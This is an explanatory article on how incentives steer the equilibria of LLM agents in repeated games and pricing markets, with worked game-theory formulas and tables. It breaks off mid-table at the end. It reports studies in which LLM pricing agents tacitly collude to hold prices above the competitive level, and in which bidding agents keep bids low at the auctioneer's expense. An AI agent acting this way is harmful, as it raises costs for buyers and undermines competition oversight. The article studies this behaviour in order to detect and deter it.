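# Steering the equilibria of language-model agents in games and markets through incentives

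## What equilibria and incentives mean for language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, repeatedly giving it a description of the agent's situation and getting back an action, such as a price, a bid or a decision to cooperate. When several LLM agents act in the same market or game, what each one earns depends on what the others do, and their joint behaviour often settles into a stable pattern, which game theorists call an equilibrium. For example, sellers may compete hard or charge like a cartel, and partners may work together or exploit each other. An incentive is any feature of the rewards or rules that makes one action more rewarding than another. Steering an equilibrium means choosing incentives so that one pattern arises rather than another.

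Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). If these tools settle on high prices, buyers will pay more.

### What the agent consists of

The pricing agent that Fish and colleagues built has become a common template. In every period the model receives a single prompt, which opens with an instruction in lay terms to make the user's long-run profit its top priority. The prompt then gives the cost of making one unit, a price ceiling, and a record of every firm's prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also includes the notes on plans and insights that the model wrote for itself in the previous period. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price.

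The model keeps nothing between calls, so the record and the notes are the agent's only memory. Nobody tells the agent how demand depends on price, or that its competitor is also a computer program. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

Other agent designs are possible, and the choice affects the outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that read the raw price record and set one price per period with agents that read a summary and return a probability distribution over prices for the next 25 periods. When each kind played against copies of itself, the first could hold prices above the competitive level, while the second drifted down towards it. A claim about the equilibrium a model reaches therefore applies to the model together with its prompt, its records and its form of output.

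### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

To describe such agents as players in a game, one has to specify who the players are, which strategies each can follow, what payoff each receives from every combination of strategies, and what each knows. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses these four elements to organise the field. A payoff is a number, such as a firm's profit in one period. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

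| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

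A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Formally, uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ* is the other players' strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would earn more by cooperating. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, while one who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 5.

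Repetition changes this. In a repeated game the same players meet again and can react to what happened before. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next period relative to the present one. Suppose both players follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

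A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting on a cooperator. The denominator is the payoff from that defection minus the payoff under retaliation. In laboratory work, δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round, which has the same effect on the sums. Cooperation requires the end of the game to be uncertain. If both players know which round is last, they both defect in it because neither can be punished afterward. Expecting this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start.

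### When a game has several equilibria

At δ = 0.9, permanent retaliation is an equilibrium, but so is defecting in every round, because nobody gains by cooperating alone with a player who always defects. Many intermediate patterns are equilibria too. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of them the players reach, and the inequality above does not determine the answer. Bichler and colleagues call the classical theory of repeated games a theory of existence and not of selection.

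*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of participants cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it could. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium therefore helps predict how often people cooperate, but about half of the participants still defected when it could be one.

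One reason is that a player who cooperates first may meet someone who always defects, a risk the inequality does not include. Under a stricter test, cooperating must be worthwhile when the other player is equally likely to follow permanent retaliation or to always defect. With the payoffs above, this requires δ ≥ 0.6. Cooperation that passes this test is called "risk dominant". In the pooled data, opening-round cooperation was 56% where the test was passed and 16% where it failed. Cooperation was still low in some treatments that passed. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates only where cooperating remained worthwhile under considerable doubt about the other player. In the present example with δ = 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile if a player believes the other will follow the retaliation rule with a probability of at least 0.2.

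### Steering with the same formula

Anyone who can change the payoffs can change these thresholds. Suppose an authority takes 1 from a player for every defection. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls to 4 and the payoff for mutual defection falls to 0, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 0.25, and less patient players can sustain cooperation. If the authority instead takes 1 from each player whenever both cooperate, the payoff for mutual cooperation falls to 2 and the condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

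| Rule | Tempting payoff | Both cooperate | Both defect | δ for permanent retaliation | δ for risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fine of 1 on each defection | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Charge of 1 on mutual cooperation | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The fine reduces the gain from defecting on a cooperator. It also removes the extra loss from being the only cooperator, since that player's payoff of 0 now equals the payoff from mutual defection. A fine above 2 would make repetition unnecessary, because defecting on a cooperator would then yield less than cooperating, even in a single round.

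An incentive that targets one form of cooperation can push players towards another. Two players can avoid the charge on mutual cooperation by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Turn-taking earns each an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 that mutual cooperation paid before the charge but more than the 2 it pays after. Under the threat of permanent retaliation, players can sustain turn-taking with a δ of only 0.25. People sometimes take turns in practice, as in an experiment Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, where the payoffs allowed turn-taking but not steady mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

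In mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules to produce a desired outcome, fines and charges are transfers, amounts added to or subtracted from each player's payoff. Hao and colleagues describe a common requirement that transfers sum to zero in expectation, so that fines on some players fund rewards for others. The fine and the charge above do not meet this requirement because the money leaves the game.

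Whether cooperation is desirable depends on how it affects people outside the game. In a cartel, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high at buyers' expense, and defect by undercutting one another. A cartel that punishes members for cutting prices imposes the fine on defection, while a competition authority that makes sellers pay when their prices are jointly high imposes the charge on mutual cooperation. The designer of a team of agents wants a low threshold and the authority wants a high one, but both can adjust the same payoffs. Sellers can also reach the cartel outcome without any agreement, by keeping prices high purely through their reactions to one another, which economists call tacit collusion.

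### The standard pricing game

Most experiments on LLM sellers use a game of Bertrand competition, meaning that firms choose prices and buyers then decide how much to buy from each. The usual version comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who used it to study an older kind of learning program. With two firms, and quantities scaled by 100 as Fish and colleagues scale them, firm i sells

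qᵢ = 100 · exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

and earns (pᵢ − 1) · qᵢ, where 1 is the cost of a unit. Economists call this logit demand. The parameter a = 2 measures the quality of the products, and a₀ = 0 the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero they become perfect substitutes and the cheaper firm takes the whole market. At 0.25 a small price cut wins some of the rival's customers but not all.

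The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price when firms play the game only once. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives it by setting the derivative of a firm's profit with respect to its own price to zero. The result is p = 1 + μ/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of potential buyers who choose that firm. Because s depends on p, the equation has to be solved numerically, which gives a price of about 1.473. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximises the two firms' total profit. It solves p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2s), where 2s replaces s because a joint owner gains nothing when a customer moves from one product to the other.

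Each firm earns about 22.3 per period at the competitive price and about 33.7 at the monopoly price. Under monopoly pricing, buyers pay more, and the share of potential buyers who purchase nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

The same formulas show that this is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two actions. If one firm charges 1.925, the other's best reply for a single period is about 1.66, which earns it 41.2 and leaves the first firm with 20.1. The threshold is therefore (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Two firms that valued the next period at 0.95 of the present one, as in the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, could easily sustain the monopoly price by threatening to return to the competitive price forever, but they could also just charge the competitive price.

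To place an observed outcome between the two benchmarks, researchers use a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. In one of the conditions Garra ran, two LLM agents charged 1.730 on average, so the index is

(1.730 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473) = 0.257/0.452 ≈ 0.569.

An average below the competitive price gives a negative number. Calvano and colleagues define the index on profits instead of prices, and the two versions do not agree. If both firms charge 1.730, each earns about 31.2, and the profit-based index is about 0.78. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so sellers collect most of the extra profit well before they reach it. The benchmarks also move with the number of firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), for example, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026)

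 uses four firms, for which the same equations give a competitive price of about 1.33 and a monopoly price of about 2.05.

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities instead of prices, and the market price falls as their total output rises, so a cartel can raise the price by restricting output. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested LLM agents in a version with several goods, and the agents divided the market among themselves.

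### How a payoff reaches an LLM agent

The thresholds above assume players who pursue the stated payoffs and weigh future payoffs by δ. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied come close to this by design. They use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation. After each period, the program moves one entry towards the profit it just earned plus δ times the highest estimated value in the next situation. A fine that lowers the profit directly lowers the entry, and the programmer sets δ.

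An LLM agent has no such table. As Fish and colleagues explain, developers train the underlying model first to predict the next piece of text and then to produce responses that satisfy people. Neither stage depends on the profits of the firm that later uses the model. The prompt states the aim of making money, and it expresses patience with the phrase "in the long run" instead of the formula's δ. Unless someone trains the model further on the game's payoffs, they can affect the agent only through the text it reads.

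Behaviour can therefore change when the incentives have not. Fish and colleagues obtained clearly different prices from two instructions that left every payoff the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplying all the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. Like restating a price in cents, this leaves every equilibrium unchanged. Cooperation rates changed in all five models, ranging across the scales from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20, from 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and only from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

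By contrast, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that multiplying payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, while raising the benefit of cooperation shifted the models' choices, as the theory would suggest. The disagreement with Han and colleagues may be partly due to the range of the numbers, since their largest shifts were near the low end of their scale, where payoffs are fractions. Their design cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written.

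The opposite failure, in which incentives change but behaviour does not, matters more to a regulator. Garra tested a penalty that the agents were never told about and could see only as lower profits in their records, but this still gave them some information to react to. If a court fines a firm a year after the event and nobody enters the fine in the prompt or the records, the firm's profit changes, but the agent setting its next price gets the same input as it would have without the fine.

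## Whether agents respond to payoffs and settle at an equilibrium

Early studies found that language models rarely settled at a steady equilibrium in repeated games. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) cites *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) as finding that strategies were unstable and differed between models. It also cites evidence that models cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma.

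Newer models play closer to equilibrium, at least when they play a game only once. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The eight newer ones defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, from 2024, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Five of the models also played Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, and most of the models gave that number when asked for a probability.

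*GENSTRAT* (2026) set ten models against exact equilibrium play in 27 games, and the frontier models broke even. GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action 99% of the time, meaning that no alternative would have done better against that opponent, but it did not randomise as the equilibrium does. Both can be true because every action in an equilibrium mix earns the same against an equilibrium opponent, so always choosing one of them does not lower the player's payoff. A different opponent could notice the habit and exploit it.

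Agents follow equilibrium predictions less closely in repeated games. Han and colleagues told their agents which round would be the last, so constant defection was the only equilibrium outcome. All five models still cooperated in more than a quarter of their decisions at every payoff scale, although half of the agents were instructed to be cooperative and half to be selfish.

In theory, agents should do better when the game has no known last round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, reasoning agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The agents must update their beliefs about the others from what they observe and learn over time to reply well. The theorem does not establish which of the many equilibria they reach. Agents that only predict the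 next move and reply to it end up near the equilibrium of the single-round game.

### Agents that put weight on each other's gains

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied two repeated games in which the players do better if they all hold back. In the resource allocation game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity, such as network bandwidth. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium, and each gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but gains 0.9.

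The other game is a form of Cournot competition. Agent i chooses a quantity xᵢ and earns xᵢ(b − X), where X is the total quantity and b is a constant. This is the profit of a seller with no costs in a market where each extra unit lowers the price by 1.

Each agent ran on Gemini Pro in a separate session and could not see the others' reasoning. The researchers varied the instructions:

| Instruction | Behaviour |
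|---|---|
| Maximise the payoff of this round only | Converged to the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximise the total over a stated number of rounds | Changed actions slowly, with results that depended on the opening moves |
| No information about the number of rounds | Wavered between short-term and long-term play |
| Maximise the total over ten rounds, with advice on cooperating | Approached the highest joint payoff |

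Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum, meaning one player's gain need not be another's loss. But the cooperative prompt they print for the resource game also includes instructions to establish low bids, signal this by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match a rival who bids low and punish one who takes advantage. The agents therefore had a cooperative strategy before the game began. The plain multi-round prompt is a better test of whether cooperation arises unaided, and its results were inconclusive.

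To describe the agents' choices, Yao and colleagues propose that agent i acts as if it maximised

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σ π̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where both sums run over the other agents. Here πᵢ is the agent's own payoff and π̂ⱼ is its estimate of agent j's payoff. The weight θᵢ measures how much it values the others' gains, and γᵢ how much it dislikes choosing a different quantity from theirs. The agents did not know one another's payoffs, and their written reasoning showed that they assumed the others were in the same position as themselves.

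A two-agent Cournot game with b = 15 shows what θ does. Agent i's payoff rises by 15 − 2xᵢ − xⱼ for a small increase in its quantity, while agent j's falls by xⱼ. If both agents have the same θ and choose the same quantity x, the γ term disappears and the resting point satisfies

15 − 3x − θx = 0, so x = 15/(3 + θ).

| θ | Quantity per agent | Price | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 |
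| 0.5 | 4.29 | 6.43 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 7.50 | 28.1 |

When the weight θ is 0, the agents are at the Nash equilibrium, and when it is 1, they maximise their joint payoff. A weight of 0.5 gives them about 82% of the possible gain. Yao and colleagues call the outcome at θ = 1 the social optimum, but it counts only the players' payoffs. If the players are sellers, it is the cartel outcome, and buyers pay 50% more than at the Nash equilibrium.

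For any fixed θ, changing the payoffs still changes where the agents settle. A subsidy of 5 per unit would raise b to 20, and two agents with θ = 1 would then each produce 20/4 = 5, the same as selfish agents without the subsidy. An authority that assumed θ = 0 would see no need for the subsidy. The right incentive depends on θ, which the authority does not set and which can change during the game.

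In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, both agents started with a quantity of 5. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, which corresponds to θ = 0.4, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, or θ = 1. In a separate test, the researchers made the rival produce 5.625. Agent 1 produced 5 in response, more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most in that round, and returned to 3.75 once the rival had cut back to 2.5. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game, when an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round and played purely for itself in the tenth. Agents reasoning by backward induction would not have cooperated in any round.

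The fitted weights describe this behaviour but were not tested as predictions of it. The researchers calculate θ from each observed quantity, so almost any choice gives some value of θ. They also propose a rule for how θ changes, which caps it at the fraction of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, this limits θ to 0.6 in the fifth round, but the value calculated from the agents' choices in that round was 1.

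Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. Groups of more than two agents cooperated when each could observe the others' individual actions. They behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff. When two agents had very different values of b, they switched abruptly from cooperating to acting in their own interest.

### Roles that outweigh payoffs

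Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested whether a description of an agent's role can override its payoffs. Four agents act as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each chooses once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 scenarios, all four acting for the environment is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for all four to do the opposite, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the Tragedy of the Commons. No scenario has both equilibria.

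The experiment varied whether agents received a persona, a short description of their role's motives, and whether they saw a table of everyone's payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer the incentives from a story. Four open models played every scenario five times under each of the four resulting conditions. With personas, the agents almost never reached the harmful equilibrium, even when they saw the payoff table. The next table shows how often all four agents played the equilibrium without personas.

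| Model | Harmful equilibrium, payoffs hidden | Harmful equilibrium, payoffs shown | Green equilibrium, payoffs hidden | Green equilibrium, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 0% | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0% | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 90 percentage points, comes from the rise from about 0% to 90% for Qwen2.5-32B. Its other headline figure is that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green. This counts only runs that ended at an equilibrium, and the agents with personas hardly ever reached one in the 12 harmful scenarios, so they were not choosing the green equilibrium over a harmful one that was also available.

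The right-hand columns complicate the claim that agents follow payoffs once the personas are removed. The payoffs in those scenarios supported the green equilibrium, so agents that followed them would have kept to it. But showing the payoffs reduced Qwen2.5-32B's success from 96.1% to 16.6%. Agents without a persona may have taken their instruction to act strategically as a reason to choose selfish-looking actions. The measure is also strict, because all four agents must make the right choice. If each did so independently 90% of the time, only 66% of runs would succeed.

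Personas also affect newer commercial models, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. In the payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, at every payoff scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the same when no payoff exceeded 1, but followed the instruction at larger scales. Because prompts can matter this much, some researchers define equilibria over users' choices of prompts instead of agents' actions.

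### Rewards and the number of partners needed

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) directly varies the payoffs in a game with more than one equilibrium. Eight agents running the small open model Qwen3-8B each decide whether to join a risky scheme, which the paper calls colluding. The scheme succeeds if at least t agents join. If it succeeds, it multiplies capital by a high reward. If it fails, those who joined lose part of their capital and the others keep theirs. Everyone joining is an equilibrium, and so is nobody joining, because an agent that joins alone loses money.

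The incentive ratio compares the possible gain with the possible loss:

k = (high reward − normal reward)/(normal reward − low reward).

If only those who joined shared in a success, an agent should join when it thought the chance of success was above 1/(1 + k). This cutoff is 80% at the lowest ratio tested (k = 0.25) and 20% at the highest (k = 4). Combining five ratios with four thresholds (t = 2, 4, 6 and 8) gave 20 settings. The agents played three rounds in each setting and saw everyone's choices after every round.

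The threshold mattered far more than the change from 80% to 20%, even though that change should have a large effect. When the scheme needed two or four agents, early attempts tended to succeed and more agents joined. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and participation often fell almost to zero. The ratio mattered mainly in borderline cases. With t = 6, for example, the original model's participation rose over time only at k = 4.

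The rules may be part of the explanation. In the sample prompt that Han, Xiong and colleagues print, a success multiplies everyone's capital, including that of agents who stayed out, so an agent gains by joining only if its own choice takes the group over the threshold. If enough others are joining anyway, its choice doesn't affect its payoff at any value of k. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the threshold and early results select the equilibrium than that Qwen3-8B is insensitive to rewards. It also suggests that an authority trying to prevent such a scheme could do better by raising the number of participants needed than by reducing the profit.

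### Agents that change course together

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so it may be the wrong test for copies of one model, which can all change at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives this result in one sentence, without the payoffs, the model or the number of runs, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. Other examples of conformity in the article include 18 of 30 agents building a game who chose the same name for their code branch, and sellers who matched each other's high prices to the penny.

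Similar players more often both cooperate or both defect. If two players each defect in 10% of rounds, they both defect in 1% of rounds when they act independently and in 10% when they always act alike. Players who always act alike also cannot gain from cheating, because neither can defect alone.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* builds this into a new definition of equilibrium. Let b be the probability that the other player makes the same change as oneself. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is then stable if the payoff from cooperating is at least the expected payoff from a defection that the other player copies with probability b:

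3 ≥ 1·b + 5(1 − b), so b ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is the same expression as the minimum δ under permanent retaliation. In both cases a defector risks meeting defection in return, either later as punishment or immediately because the other player copies the move. At b = 0 the definition becomes the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 identical players must choose whichever common strategy is best for all of them.

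Anthropic's agents acted alike and still ended up at mutual defection, so similarity alone is not enough for cooperation. The agents must also take their similarity into account when they choose, and models differ in whether they do. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the prompt described the other agent's decision-making as 100% similar to its own, reasoning that defecting was better whatever the other did. Six of the other models went from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at between 60% and 80%.

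A tendency to give the same answer can also prevent agents from reaching an equilibrium that requires them to differ. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people open-ended questions, such as naming any city. Some participants had no incentive to match or differ, some won only if their answer matched another participant's, and some won only if it differed. Each model was paired with a copy of itself, and the table shows how often two answers matched.

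| Incentive | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 4% |

The models responded to both incentives, but when they needed to differ, they were still much more alike than people were. Pairing different models reduced agreement, as did raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

### Payoff changes in newer and larger models

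The similarity experiment provides the clearest evidence that recent models can respond to payoffs, because the theory predicts where their behaviour should change. Under the initial payoffs in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cooperation becomes worthwhile at 50% similarity. Adding 3 to the benefit that each player's cooperation gives the other lowers this threshold to 20%, and a larger increase lowers it to about 10%. With these higher benefits, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once similarity reached a point between 10% and 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more, though less consistently, and GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated.

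These results are based on ten samples per decision and a similarity score stated in the prompt. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the prompt said the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how the other agent will play.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents cooperate more when future rounds matter more. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents share gossip about past behaviour and decide whether to help one another. Most models cooperated more as the weight on the future increased from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, most clearly those built for reasoning. By contrast, *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation under plain repetition did not depend on the probability of another round.

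Experiments that change payoffs mostly use small or inexpensive models, and some of these models' failures probably come from limited ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached the harmful equilibrium in the persona study, which required four agents to read a table of 64 payoffs. A model that plays 27 games almost perfectly should manage this easily. Ballestero and colleagues found a similar spread among models from 2025 or earlier. When rewarded for differing, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

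Other results could hold in stronger models, because they concern what an agent tries to achieve. A capable model given a role may understand the payoffs perfectly and still put the role first. Greater ability may even move agents further from the Nash prediction. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. This theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Two similar agents that reason this way could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with no fine to encourage it.

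## How pricing agents come to charge more than the competitive price

Concern about collusion by pricing software predates language models. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs play the standard pricing game against each other. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous period, so it kept a table with a value for each price under each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. It tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose those with the highest values. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but their prices settled well above the competitive level. They also learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then raising them again over several periods.

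It was doubtful whether this could happen in a real market. Fish and colleagues point out that such programs need a long and costly training period and that competitors can easily exploit them. Bichler and colleagues cite later work in which the result depended on how much the programs experimented and on the structure of the market. In their own tests, PPO, a learning program that also aims at profit over time, moved to the competitive price in five of seven markets. Aiming at future profit is therefore not enough to produce high prices. LLMs remove the training obstacle because their developers have already trained them, so a seller can use one immediately.

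Sellers can come to charge more than the competitive price in several ways, and the price alone does not show which one occurred. They may agree explicitly, telling one another what they will charge. They may collude tacitly, each keeping its price up because it expects a cut to provoke another cut. Or they may charge a high price without colluding, for example because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Bichler and colleagues found a likely case of the last kind with UCB, a learning rule that favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. Two copies of UCB stayed near the price ceiling, although the rule ignores the rival's price and has no mechanism for punishing a price cut.

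Researchers differ in how they use the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues apply "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. This definition can include all three cases. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning.

### Two prompts that both ask for profit

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market, because a model that cannot find the best price without a rival would be of little use for studying competition. GPT-4 came close to the monopoly price within 100 periods in all three of its runs, and none of the other models did so in any run. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 for the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024.

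Two GPT-4 agents then faced each other for 300 periods. Both had the same prompt, which asked for long-run profit and encouraged them to explore many pricing strategies. The researchers compared two endings to this instruction, with 21 runs for each:

- The profitability prompt told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The sales prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

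Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The profitability prompt led to much higher prices than the sales prompt, some above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. The table gives the averages for the sales prompt and for two later experiments. The second column in each pair is a collusion index, one based on prices and the other on profits.

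| Prompt and model | Price | Price index | Profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| Sales prompt, GPT-4 | 1.689 | 0.48 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| Sales prompt preferring early profit, GPT-4 | 1.685 | 0.47 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| Profitability prompt, GPT-5.2 | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 1 | 33.7 | 1 |

The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026, so the high prices were not limited to an old model. But the firms do not look like a smoothly working cartel. Two firms that both charged 1.79 in every period would earn about 32.5 each, but these firms averaged 27.2, which suggests that prices varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs. The median price, 1.72, was also below the average.

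Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales. Both groups said yes in 20 out of 20 trials. This suggests that the sales prompt lowered prices through what it emphasised, rather than by telling agents something they did not know.

The early-profit version of the prompt tests the theory's prediction that less patient sellers find high prices harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues told the agents that receiving profit sooner is always better than receiving it later. Prices hardly moved, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future at all made the agents think about it more. The result is only weak evidence against the theory, because the prompt did not specify how much better early profit is. Under the threat of permanent retaliation, sellers can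 sustain the monopoly price at any δ above 0.39, and a seller who prefers early profit can still have a δ well above that.

Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality. A related experiment used first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders both value an item at v, competition should push their bids up to v and leave them no profit. Agents came close to this, with an average profit of 0.006v, when they were reminded that higher bids win more often. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned 0.115v, at the auctioneer's expense. That is still far below the 0.5v that each member of a perfect cartel would earn on average by bidding almost nothing.

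### Why an agent keeps its price up

To find out how the agents reacted to each other, Fish and colleagues regressed each agent's price on its own price and its rival's price from the previous period. The regression used periods 101 to 300 and allowed each run to have its own average price level.

| | Profitability prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
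| Effect of rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

If a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profitability prompt would lower its own price by about 0.01 in the next period. An agent with the sales prompt would lower its price by about 0.002, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Because an agent's price also depends on its own last price, the reaction fades gradually. Fish and colleagues read this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments that are stronger under the profitability prompt, which also produces higher prices.

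The estimated reactions are small, however. If both firms charged the monopoly price of 1.925 and one permanently cut its price to 1.66, a reaction of the estimated size would eventually bring the other's price down to about 1.87. The firm that cut would then earn about 39 per period instead of 33.7, so undercutting would be profitable. Agents may react more sharply to a large, deliberate cut than to everyday price changes, but a regression on ordinary play cannot show whether they do.

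The agents' notes are more direct evidence of what they expected. The researchers went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it choose a price again. They did this for both agents in all 42 runs, for each of periods 2 to 13 and with three sentences, which gave 3,024 new prices. They then repeated this with four sentences that recommended undercutting. The next table shows the average change from the original price.

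| Implanted plan | Profitability prompt | Sales prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
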